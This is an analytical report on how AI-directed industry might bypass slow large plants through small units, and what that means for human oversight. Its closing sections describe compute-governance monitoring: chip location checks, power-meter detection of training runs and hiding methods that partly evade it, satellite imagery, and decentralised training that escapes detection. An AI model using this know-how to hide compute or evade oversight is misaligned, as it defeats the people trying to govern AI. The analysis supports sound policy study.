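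A company could also use standard parts in a tailored plant. If builders learn at the full 10 percent rate on the standard parts and not at all on the rest, tailored plants become the better choice once standard parts make up about two-thirds of the build cost. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) suggests that engineers could store each supplier's prefabricated unit as a set of files and import it into new plant designs, much as programmers import software libraries. However, using more standard parts leaves less of the plant to tailor, which makes it harder to save 10 percent by tailoring.

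### AI agents and an ammonia plant

The clearest public figures on AI plant design come from one case at Delft University of Technology. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes AI agents that turned a written brief into a preliminary design for a plant making 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. The agents, which all used Claude Opus 5.5, produced a working simulation, piping diagrams, a three-dimensional layout, equipment specifications, a hazard study and a cost estimate.

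The design sessions cost $224 in model usage fees, 40 percent of which went to layout and the work that followed from it. The engineering stage took about 27 hours, with eight human interventions. The design's pressures, emissions and energy use looked plausible where they could be compared with published figures for ammonia plants.

This doesn't show that a $200 million design now costs $224, because the design was preliminary. Three of its eight pressure-relief valves still had no required capacity specified. No independent engineer had reviewed the design, and the cost excludes both that review and human expertise. The study also didn't measure how long an engineering team would have taken. Making ammonia from gas is one of the best-documented processes in chemical engineering, so the agents didn't have to invent anything.

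The tests of the automatic checks are more informative. The checks caught all 19 faults that the researcher planted with the rules in mind. A separate agent then planted 12 faults without seeing the rules, and the checks identified only four. Five others set off a general warning that something had changed, and three set off nothing. One of those three changed a valve so that it would open instead of close when its control failed.

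In another test, an agent had to raise the plant's capacity by 20 percent. The work took 49 minutes and cost $8.55, and the checks then showed no errors. But the agent hadn't enlarged any pipes, and 36 of them would have carried fluid faster than their design allowed. The agent reported this itself. Its tight budget may partly explain why the work was unfinished.

### Cheap drafts still need checking

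Schweidtmann expects the cost of first drafts to fall much faster than the cost of checking them. The ten-site example instead assumed that the whole design became ten times cheaper. Suppose drafting accounts for $120 million of a $200 million design and checking for $80 million. If only drafting becomes ten times cheaper, the design still costs $92 million and a tailored plant $992 million. A company with ten tailored plants pays for ten sets of checks, while the maker of a standard unit pays for one. The standard unit therefore keeps much of its advantage if AI drafts well but can't check its own work.

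Claims of large time savings have less evidence behind them. Schweidtmann and Demeyer write that AI agents could one day cut plant engineering from years to weeks and design iterations from weeks to hours. They mention faster iterations in early industrial projects, but the details are confidential, and Demeyer founded a company that sells such software. They also cite a measured saving in manufacturing, but it came from better-organised data rather than AI. Replacing drawings with a shared digital model cut the time from design to inspection by about three-quarters.

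The evidence from chip design covers only parts of the process, so it doesn't show how much sooner a finished chip could arrive. Google says its AlphaChip system arranges the blocks of a chip in hours, while engineers take weeks or months. Researchers in San Diego who tested the method in 2023 found that older software often did as well or better, but Google disputed how they ran the test. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that another system, AlphaEvolve, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip.

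In July 2025, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a plan to use AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports in reactor license applications, but they reported no measured savings. Even if AI sped up this paperwork, the regulator would still have to do its own review. American regulators typically charge $54 million to certify a design. If each tailored reactor needed a review that expensive, the review would cost more than twice as much as a $20 million design.

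### How much delay a finished design could remove

Builders often start construction before the design is complete, then receive change orders, which are instructions to change things they have already built. For example, unfinished engineering has already delayed Darlington's first reactor. The best estimate of how much time a finished design might save comes from Stewart and Shirvan's construction model, mentioned earlier. *Capital cost evaluation of advanced reactor designs under uncertainty and risk* (Stewart, 2022) describes the model in detail.

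Stewart started from the 188 licence amendments and exemptions that Westinghouse requested for the third reactor at Vogtle, many of them design changes. He matched them to a list of 226 construction tasks, so tasks with more amendments at Vogtle were likely to have more change orders in the model. Each change order made crews redo the work they had finished, on average a fifth of the task, and lowered their productivity. The model also included human error and late deliveries, and Stewart ran it 1,000 times for each of eight reactor designs.

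The median delay for a first reactor, averaged over the eight designs, was 19 months when workers were plentiful and 28 months when they were scarce. Change orders explained 73 percent of the variation in delay between runs, human error 23 percent and late deliveries 4 percent. These percentages are not shares of the months lost, but if change orders also caused 73 percent of the delay itself, they would account for about 14 months when workers were plentiful and 20 when they were scarce.

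Judging from later reactors in the model, a complete design could remove at most about 16 or 22 months of the first reactor's delay. Change orders stopped after the first reactor, but the fifth to tenth were still three or six months late, almost entirely because of human error, and crews on a first reactor would make at least as many mistakes. The likely saving is perhaps a year to a year and a half, because inexperienced crews make more mistakes and some deliveries would still be late.

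The saving in money is smaller. When Stewart modeled a large boiling-water reactor without change orders, as if its design were complete, the median total cost fell by only 5 to 6 percent, although very expensive outcomes became rarer. Learning from the first unit to the tenth cut capital costs by 30 to 45 percent, so repetition saved several times as much as a complete design.

A complete design still helps tailored plants more than standard ones, because every tailored plant is the first of its kind. If a complete design cut the cost of building each tailored plant in the ten-site example by 5.5 percent, the total would fall from $920 million to about $870 million, an average saving of about $5 million a site. The standard unit would get this saving only on its first copy, but it would still be cheaper.

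Forsyth and colleagues compare a well-run American reactor project with a typical one from 1987 and attribute 47.7 percent of the $1.31 billion cost difference to rework. They attribute 36 percent of the rework to incomplete design and another 43 percent to the design and management team. Finishing the design first would therefore remove about 17 percent of the cost difference, and a design and management team that made no mistakes would remove about another 20 percent. These shares depend heavily on assumptions about how competent each company was.

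Neither estimate shows that AI could deliver a complete design before work starts. Stewart notes that engineers sometimes finish a design only during the first build, when they find out whether crews can construct its new features. A design that is complete in one country may also need changes in another. Japan had built the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor and American regulators had approved it, but its developer still spent several years and more than £2 billion on redesign and licensing for Britain.

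### How AI also helps small units

Cheap design also makes it easier to develop new small products. Suppose a manufacturer earns $10,000 per machine above the cost of production. Designing the machine and its production line costs $200 million, and the factory's tools cost another $100 million, so the manufacturer has to sell 30,000 machines to break even. If AI cuts the design cost to $20 million, the break-even point falls to 12,000. Many industrial processes have no small version because too few customers would buy one, and cheaper design could make some of these small versions worth developing. Once design is this cheap, tools account for most of the upfront cost, so cheaper ways to make them would matter more than further savings on design.

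Automation could reduce large plants' advantage in construction labour, as well as the advantage in operating labour described earlier. *Evaluating Labor Needs for Fleet-Scale Deployments*, by Stewart, Wilkinson and Krellenstein of the nuclear company Alva Energy, estimates that building 200 gigawatts of American reactors at 13 gigawatts a year would take about 117,000 site workers using 290-megawatt reactors, compared with 62,000 using 1,117-megawatt reactors.

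Their figures imply about 18.6 hours of direct site labour per kilowatt for the small reactor and 9.9 for the large one. At the roughly $52 an hour they use, the small reactor costs about $450 more per kilowatt in site labour. If robots did the same work at a fifth of the price, the difference would fall to about $90. The small reactor would still need more concrete and steel per kilowatt.

Simulation could favour tailored plants instead. If engineers can find problems in a computer model that they would otherwise discover during construction, they need to build fewer copies to learn from. Suppose simulation gave the builders of every new design as much experience as three finished plants. In the ten-site example, with $20 million designs, the standard unit would cost about $733 million a site and the tailored plant about $749 million. With five plants' worth of experience, the two would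 cost about the same.

Simulation is unlikely to replace that much experience soon. Chip designers simulate their products thoroughly before manufacture, but in a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14 percent of projects succeeded with their first chips. A plant includes things that are much harder to model, such as soil, weather and the order in which crews can reach a pipe. Engineers often lack the measurements they need to simulate a new chemical process, so they have to build something to get them.

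### Tests that run in real time

Cheap AI design work can't speed up tests that measure how something changes over time. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days. The standard certification tests for solar panels include 1,000 hours (about six weeks) in hot, damp air. American researchers spent about 12 years getting a heat-resistant alloy approved for high-temperature reactors, partly because metal stretches very slowly under load. The American programme to qualify coated nuclear fuel began in 2002, and its first test inside a reactor lasted nearly three years.

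AI could reduce the number of failed tests by choosing better materials, and it could write the reports. Engineers can also speed up some kinds of ageing with extra heat or stress, but they must show that the product would fail in the same way under normal conditions. Reviews, equipment qualification, inspection and testing accounted for much of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987, according to research that Forsyth and colleagues cite. Producing the documents more cheaply would remove only part of that expense.

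The maker of a standard unit has to qualify the design only once, whereas each tailored plant with new equipment may need new tests. The ten tailored plants could avoid most of the wait for tests if they used only qualified parts, which is another reason to limit tailoring to layout and foundations.

Small units also provide operating evidence faster. A regulator who wants 95 percent confidence that a machine has less than one serious failure per 1,000 years of operation needs about 3,000 machine-years without a failure. Three thousand small machines could provide that in one year, while ten large plants would need 300 years, so regulators have to rely more on analysis and component tests for large plants. But a year of operation, even with thousands of machines, wouldn't reveal a part that wears out after ten years.

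## Which lead times an AI-directed build-up could avoid

An AI-directed industry could probably avoid most of the wait for power stations and data-centre buildings, because small or factory-made substitutes for both are already on sale. Companies building data centres already use small generators to save time. This has worked, but so many buyers have done it that some small generators now have long waits too. The wait for new chip factories would be harder to avoid, because they take years to build and nothing small can replace them.

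### What growth forecasts assume about slow plants

Some of the fastest growth forecasts leave out construction time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a humanoid robot costing about $100,000 could earn back its price in six months, so owners who reinvested everything could double the number of robots twice a year. This holds only if factory construction isn't a bottleneck. The paper also compares future industry to duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. But duckweed grows that fast partly because each plant contains everything it needs to make another, and no factory is close to being that self-contained.

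*The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots run whole factories, and eventually machines may build things at the molecular scale. The early gains would come from using existing plants better, without new construction.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* includes construction time but assumes it is short. In its model, an automated economy doubles in 1.2 years if structures take an average of six months to become useful and everything else takes one month. The model has only these two delays, so it gives a chip factory the same construction delay as a warehouse.

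*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from today's American economy, which makes too few machines and too little metal for rapid growth. In its projection, output of both doubles within months. Energy production is the slowest of the critical sectors. It takes 2.4 years to double if new capital works immediately, and about four years if new capital starts working after an average delay of four to six months. The next doubling takes a little over two years.

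Other forecasts are slower. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the build-up. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. A speaker in Asterisk expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

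A reader who shared Forethought's podcast featuring Binder commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. His work has the same limitation for plants that are slow to build, because his averages suggest that an economy could tolerate the delays but can't show whether one missing product would stall everything else.

### The slowest step without a substitute

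Project managers call the longest chain of dependent steps in a project its critical path. If several items can arrive in parallel and crews then need a time *t*ₑ to install and test them, the project takes

*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ) + *t*ₑ

Suppose a data centre needs a large gas turbine that takes 60 months to arrive, transformers that take 30, a building that takes 24 and chips that take 12. If all of these start at the same time, and installation and testing take another four months, the project takes 64 months. Halving the time for the transformers, building and chips would not shorten it. Replacing the turbine with a power source that arrives within 30 months would cut the total to 34 months, because the transformers would then determine the schedule.

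| Successive changes to the original plan | Slowest item | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Turbine, 60 months | 64 months |
| Use gas engines that take 18 months | Transformers, 30 months | 34 months |
| Avoid the large transformers | Building, 24 months | 28 months |
| Use a prefabricated building that takes 12 months | Engines, 18 months | 22 months |

The typical wait for transformers, as mentioned earlier, is 30 months. According to Counting Atoms (2026), an anonymous website, a 100-megawatt campus needs two to four large transformers at its grid substation and 20 to 50 smaller ones inside the campus. On-site engines can often feed the internal network directly, so the owner may not need the large transformers.

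Jones and Tonetti apply a similar idea to whole economies. They argue that automation speeds up growth very slowly because of "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly and are hard to replace. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can make up for another. If two equally important tasks have an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of one only doubles output. The weak links in their model are tasks that people still do, so full automation would remove them. Plants that are slow to build could then limit growth in the same way.

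People can also redesign production to need less of a scarce input. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research that attributes much of Britain's growth in the Industrial Revolution to its falling dependence on land. The table considers whether a fast build-up could avoid the lead times for five things it would need. Many of these times are rough estimates.

| Need | Slow route | Substitute | Readiness | Remaining wait |
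|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Large gas plant, 5–7 years | Engines, small turbines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries | In commercial use | A few months to 3 years |
| Data centres | Custom building, 2–3 years | Prefabricated or converted building | In commercial use | 4–12 months, if power and chips are ready |
| Robots | New factory, 6–9 months in China and over 2 years in most Western countries | Converted car factory | Factories are ready, but capable robots aren't | 6–10 months, then more time for gearboxes |
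| Metals | New mine, often over 10 years | Scrap, or a more abundant metal | In use, but scrap is limited | 1–3 years for new furnaces |
| Advanced chips | New factory, 4–5 years | None, though older factories can be upgraded | Upgrades are routine | About 2 years |

Factory space doesn't yet limit robot production. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics has a factory that can make over 10,000 robots a year but expected to ship only "hundreds" in 2025. If robots became useful enough to sell in large numbers, precision gearboxes would probably run short first. Denain and Rivière estimate that existing gearbox factories could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output. But making gearboxes doesn't require clean rooms, and they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold within about three years of a surge in demand.

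Designers could avoid waiting for many new copper mines by using aluminium, which can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment with today's designs would take about that much again. Mining it would take 35 years at the present rate of 23 million tonnes a year. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, aluminium cables need about 1.6 times the cross-section of copper ones to carry the same current but weigh half as much, and aluminium motors are about 1.3 times larger and heavier. Aluminium smelters would also need more electricity.

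### How data-centre builders avoid the turbine queue

Large data centres are the closest real-world test of these substitutions. Many planned American sites need over 300 megawatts and should be finished in two or three years, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*. Large gas turbines take much longer to get. The average American wait is six years, according to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*, and *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) reports delivery dates in 2032.

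As with transformers, buyers spend most of this time waiting in a queue. Worldwide orders exceed 100 gigawatts a year, but factories can make only 60 to 70, according to cash.ch. Each year of orders at that pace adds about half a year to the wait.

Builders have responded by buying smaller machines. These include the aeroderivative turbines mentioned earlier, which are derived from jet engines, reciprocating engines, which use pistons as car engines do, and fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Some companies have even gone back to packaged boilers, which leave the factory assembled and supply steam to a separate turbine. The efficiencies and most of the delivery times below are approximate.

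| Equipment | Typical unit size | Delivery time | Share of the gas's energy turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | 400–800 MW | 5–7 years | 60–64% |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months, sometimes longer | About 40% |
| Reciprocating engine | 2–20 MW | 1–3 years | 42–48% |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 3–12 months | 50–60% |
| Packaged boiler and steam turbine | 10–50 MW | 1–3 years | 25–35% |

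Anthropic placed the largest engine order by a technology company so far, agreeing to buy 1.7 gigawatts of engines from Caterpillar for $3.4 billion, according to Bryce's *Anthropic Goes Otto*. That is $2,000 per kilowatt. A new gas turbine costs about $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt, according to cash.ch, so the smaller machines are no longer obviously more expensive. The AI infrastructure company Crusoe ordered 13 aeroderivative turbines totaling 650 megawatts. Some developers put more than 100 small turbines of different makes on one site.

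Lower efficiency matters little to these buyers. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, fuel for a large combined-cycle plant costs about $22 per megawatt-hour of electricity, compared with $30 for engines and $45 for boilers. Engines would add about $70 million a year to the fuel bill of a 1-gigawatt data centre running all year. But its computing equipment costs roughly $30 billion and may last five years, so leaving it idle for a month wastes about $500 million, enough to pay for about seven years of the extra fuel.

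Batteries store energy but don't produce it. They can smooth sudden swings in a data centre's demand and supply power for the seconds before a spare engine starts. Together with solar panels, they can also replace much of the gas. Running a 100-megawatt site on solar power takes about 400 megawatts of panels at a capacity factor of 25 percent. Storing enough energy to run it for 16 hours takes 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries, with packs costing about $140 million at 2026 prices. The site would still need engines for cloudy weeks, but not a large turbine.

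### New shortages after the switch

The rush for small machines has lengthened the wait for them. Bryce estimates that orders for gas engines for on-site power grew by nearly 49 percent in nine months. One equipment broker told cash.ch that a new pair of 14.5-megawatt turbines would have taken five years to arrive. He sold a used pair for $12.5 million, about a third of the new price. Analysts doubt that there are enough used machines to offset much of the delay.

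The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* says that turbine orders more than doubled, from 399 in 2024 to 846 in 2025, while the average size fell from 146 to 119 megawatts. It also describes shortages of the special metals, castings, coatings and skilled workers needed to make turbines.

A small unit helps most when its supply chain is separate from that of the large plant it replaces. Small turbines use many of the same materials and skills as large ones, so buying more of them doesn't end shortages of either. Piston engines don't need the heat-resistant blades that turbines do, and solar panels need no turbine parts.

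Data-centre builders have also reduced the time needed to put up the building. Manufacturers assemble power and cooling equipment, or even whole server rooms, in transportable modules while crews prepare the ground. Suppliers often claim this cuts construction time by 30 to 50 percent. Meta has housed servers in tent-like structures, and xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in a former appliance factory after 122 days of work.

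A building that can get power quickly still needs skilled workers to construct it. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* says a 250,000-square-foot data centre can require about 1,500 tradespeople, and calls finding them the final obstacle for many projects. Prefabrication moves some of this work into factories. Capable robots could remove the labour shortage altogether, so it is much less likely to limit an AI-directed industry than to limit today's builders.

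### Memory and new chip factories

Chips have no comparable shortcut. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. High-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory of the same capacity, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and computers. Reuters reported in August 2026 that memory makers expected the shortage to last until 2030.

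Much of that wait is the time it takes to build new factories. Micron broke ground in Idaho in 2022 and planned to produce its first wafers there in mid-2027. It began building in New York in January 2026 and expected production to start around 2030. Using an existing building is faster. In January 2026 Micron agreed to buy a factory in Taiwan that already had a clean room, and it expected substantial output from the second half of 2027.

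Binder's reply, that an economy can build more chip factories, works well once growth is steady. Suppose chip output doubles every year and factories take four years to build. If companies spend evenly during construction, unfinished factories contain about 4.4 times as much capital as finished ones. If finished chip factories are 1 percent of the economy's capital, the unfinished ones add only 4.4 percent.

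Construction of a factory must start four years before it opens. If an industrial explosion began unexpectedly, nobody would have started the extra factories it needed. For the first few years, the economy would have to rely on existing chips and factories already under construction, and on upgrading both and using them better.

How much chip supply would limit the build-up depends on how much computing each automated worker needs. On Binder's central estimate, a server with eight H100 chips could do the mental work of about 130 people. The one to two million H100s that TSMC made in 2024 could then do the work of 16 to 33 million people. If each automated worker needed 100 times as much computing, the same chips could replace only 160,000 to 330,000. The estimate he uses has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so chips could be either a minor constraint or the main one.

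### Converting existing factories

The strongest reason to think a build-up could avoid long construction times is that much of industry already exists. American carmakers switched to making aircraft and tanks during the Second World War. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* applies the same idea to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing perhaps 135 billion kilograms in total. If the same factories could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year.

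That figure is a rough upper limit, since weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. Today's gearbox factories could supply gearboxes for less than a thousandth of those robots. Converting an existing plant still saves time. Ford's factory in Louisville took eight to ten months to switch to electric cars, according to Denain and Rivière, whereas a new Western factory takes two years or more.

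Wartime production suggests that fast scale-up is possible, but estimates of its speed differ. A reader commenting on *How quickly could robots scale up?* guesses that combat aircraft production rose tenfold in one to two years and then doubled yearly. Denain and Rivière's figures for American fighters imply 2.8-fold growth a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 27 months. Synthetic rubber was harder to scale up because there was almost no existing industry to convert, and building one took four years.

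Binder finds that reusing existing capital would do little for the economy as a whole. In his model, dismantling it and using the parts elsewhere speeds up the growth of energy production by a few months at most, even with almost no waste. Most capital is already making things people need, and much of the rest is housing. But those few months are an average, and the gain at a single bottleneck can be much larger. Micron's factory in Taiwan is an example, because an empty clean room is far more useful to a memory maker than office space of the same value.

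### Using small units while large ones are built

An industry can use both small units and large plants. A data centre can start on engines while its owner waits for a grid connection or a large turbine, then keep the engines as backup or move them to another site. The large plant still takes six years, but fewer other projects have to wait for it.

Using small engines while a large plant is being built works well for power because both produce electricity. If the engines start after 18 months and the large plant after six years, a 100-megawatt site gains 450 megawatt-years of electricity before the large plant opens. That electricity could run robots, furnaces or a factory that makes more engines. Early power should be especially valuable because energy is the slowest of the critical sectors in Binder's transition model.

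Solar power and storage require more capital than fossil fuel power. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds that, at today's prices, an economy running on solar and storage would grow more slowly than one burning fossil fuels, even as the fuels become harder to extract. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, which could narrow the gap. The fastest route at first may therefore be to combine panels and batteries from existing factories with whatever gas engines are available.

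Early power from small generators speeds up the building of a large plant only if a shortage of electricity, or of something made with it, would otherwise have delayed the work. A chip factory with power on its first day still has to install and test its machines, and no small factory can make advanced chips in the meantime.

### What more money can buy

Spending more can pay for work to be done in parallel. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts with a simple model in which investors put part of today's economic output into a fully automated sector. Investing 13 percent a year doubles total output in about five years, while investing 0.1 percent takes about twelve, so spending 130 times as much cuts the wait by a little more than half.

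His more detailed model has a similar limit. Raising the share of output that an economy saves from 30 to 70 percent speeds up growth considerably, but saving more than about 70 percent doesn't help, because the factories that make machines and metals are already growing as fast as they can.

Average gas turbine prices rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to The Vanguard USA, but large turbines still took more than five years to obtain. A buyer who bids more can move up the queue, but this pushes another buyer back. High prices also attract new supply, though more slowly. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the Italian manufacturer has re-entered the American market while the three largest companies expand production.

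Forecasts differ on how soon this will help. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects waits to start falling by 2027. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect yearly capacity to reach 111 gigawatts in 2030, still short of the 129 gigawatts of demand, according to cash.ch.

Money can save more time if companies spend it before they need the output. Suppose a chip factory takes 18 months to build, nine to equip and 12 to reach full production, for a total of 39 months. As with panel factories, ordering more of them doesn't shorten that time. Keeping finished, empty buildings ready would cut it to 21 months. Memory makers have been reluctant to build far ahead because earlier gluts led to heavy losses, so governments or large customers would probably have to pay for the empty buildings.

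## What small-unit industry would mean for human oversight

Long construction times slow industrial growth, but they also give people time to notice a new plant and decide whether to allow it. An AI-directed industry that switched to small units would give much less warning. Governments would still have some control over the factories that make the units, because a few companies or countries dominate several of these supply chains. Advanced chips would remain the easiest part of a build-up to control, and robots could become the hardest.

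### Why large plants are easier to govern

The most detailed proposals for overseeing AI through physical equipment are for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) made the first full case for it, arguing that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people.

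Part of the reason is that large data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and only around 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. A chip's owner can also stop others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. The supply chain is concentrated, since TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and depends on a single supplier for the machines that print them.

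With this information, a government could see who can train the most powerful AI systems, steer chips towards some uses and cut off developers who break the rules. But Sastry and colleagues accept that somebody could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that training spread over many sites would be harder to detect. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

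Some researchers have built treaty proposals on these features. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that member countries locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, at a monitored site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests joint checks at data-centre entrances and cameras inside to detect anyone adding or removing chips.

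Large reactors and smelters are also easy to spot, slow to build and dependent on a few suppliers. But these proposals deal with computing, and nobody has tried to apply them to a whole AI-directed industry.

### Tracking chips and measuring power

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have got some through. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours checking a chip's location by exchanging signals with it, backed up by physical inspections. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server that contacted it. CSET expects such a system to produce useful leads at a feasible cost, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

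CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the US government had announced a rule on remote access two weeks earlier, because customers could otherwise get around the export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

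Congress is also considering a law that would require location checks. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that officials could use the checks to find a smuggled chip but not to switch it off. One of the bill's sponsors plans to propose a stricter system next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

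Power meters could show what a data centre's chips are doing without relying on its owner. During training, chips alternate between computing and communicating about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for this pattern. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Over a full day, it also caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best hiding method they found. In small-scale tests, that method required 93 to 267 percent more computing.

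These results are promising, but nobody has tested the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off false alarms. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, finds that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing could occur.

Satellite images give an independent check on construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with official information, and concludes that company announcements and permits aren't reliable enough on their own. Large sites have recognisable rows of generators and cooling fans, but smaller data centres in existing buildings may look like any other building.

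### Less warning and more places to watch

The table shows how quickly a data centre's outward signs disappear as it gets smaller, using estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

| Computing power | Electricity use | Outward signs | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
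| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records do little to identify the smallest sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use about 100 kilowatts. A site that runs on its own solar panels may have no utility records at all.

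Dangerous AI systems may also need fewer chips over time. Scher and colleagues cite research that found that the computing needed to train a system to a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 a little over four years from now.

Short construction times further reduce the warning governments get. Suppose a government needs a year to notice a new industry, understand it and agree on a response. In that year, an industry that doubles every four years grows by 19 percent, while one that doubles every six months becomes four times as large. Small units may already be running by the time officials act, which would be too late to stop them during construction.

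Nuclear inspections have had a similar problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an early inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In every case, though, other countries discovered the weapons programme or its government abandoned it before it produced a weapon.

AI training may spread across many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that methods which need less communication between chips could make training harder to detect and shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the largest training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. Running finished AI systems is even easier to spread out. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that many small sites could together rival one large site, even if each was too small to detect.

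The largest AI training runs over the public internet had used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest conventional runs, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). They were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips to do so this decade. A rich company or government could instead split a run among its own data centres, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that each centre would still be too big to keep secret, and that laying fibre-optic cable between them would be easy to notice.

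### Why control could move to the factory

Small products usually come from large factories, so a government can monitor those factories instead of searching for every unit. Deliveries also leave records. A gigawatt of solar panels fills roughly 2,500 shipping containers, each with customs, shipping and payment documents. In Pakistan, where most owners never registered their panels, import figures still showed how fast solar was growing, but not where the panels went.

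Chip records have similar gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but only 15 percent of the total to a known site. They think a more thorough search would still leave around a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because they all come from the same few factories, even when they go to small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding existing hidden chips the step most likely to fail.

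If inspectors know where all the sites are, a violation spread over many sites is easier to discover than one confined to a single site. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 registered sites are breaking the rules. Inspectors who visit 300 sites at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, assuming they recognise it when they see it. If only one site is breaking the rules, the chance is 3 percent.

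Trade records are useful only while the industry buys from outsiders. An AI-directed industry that made its own panels and batteries on its own land would leave few such records, although satellites could still see its factories.

Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty they could accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test ban negotiations, when American and Soviet leaders couldn't agree on inspections. The resulting treaty left out underground tests, which required the most intrusive checks. An agreement on AI-directed industry could leave out small sites for the same reason.

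### Power, metals, batteries, robots and chips

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few sites or suppliers that whoever controls it can slow or stop the later stages. The table gives a rough judgement of how redesigning around small units would affect the chokepoints in five supply chains.

| Supply chain | Effect of a redesign | Best remaining place to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Moves the chokepoint | Polysilicon and wafer factories |
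| Metals | Mostly leaves it, but it was weak already | Smelters and steelworks |
| Batteries | Moves it | Factories for cells and electrode materials |
| Robots | Removes most of it within a few years | Gearbox factories at first, then chips |
| Advanced chips | Leaves it | Chip, memory and lithography suppliers |

A large gas plant needs permits, a grid connection, a turbine from one of a few manufacturers and a constant supply of fuel. An industry with its own panels and batteries can avoid most of these, but it depends on a solar supply chain that China dominates. Cutting off new panels would stop the industry from expanding, but its existing panels could run for 25 years. A government could stop gas engines much sooner by cutting off their fuel. Binder's panels, which last one year, would give suppliers more influence, since a buyer that lost its supply would run out of power within about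 a year unless it could make its own panels.

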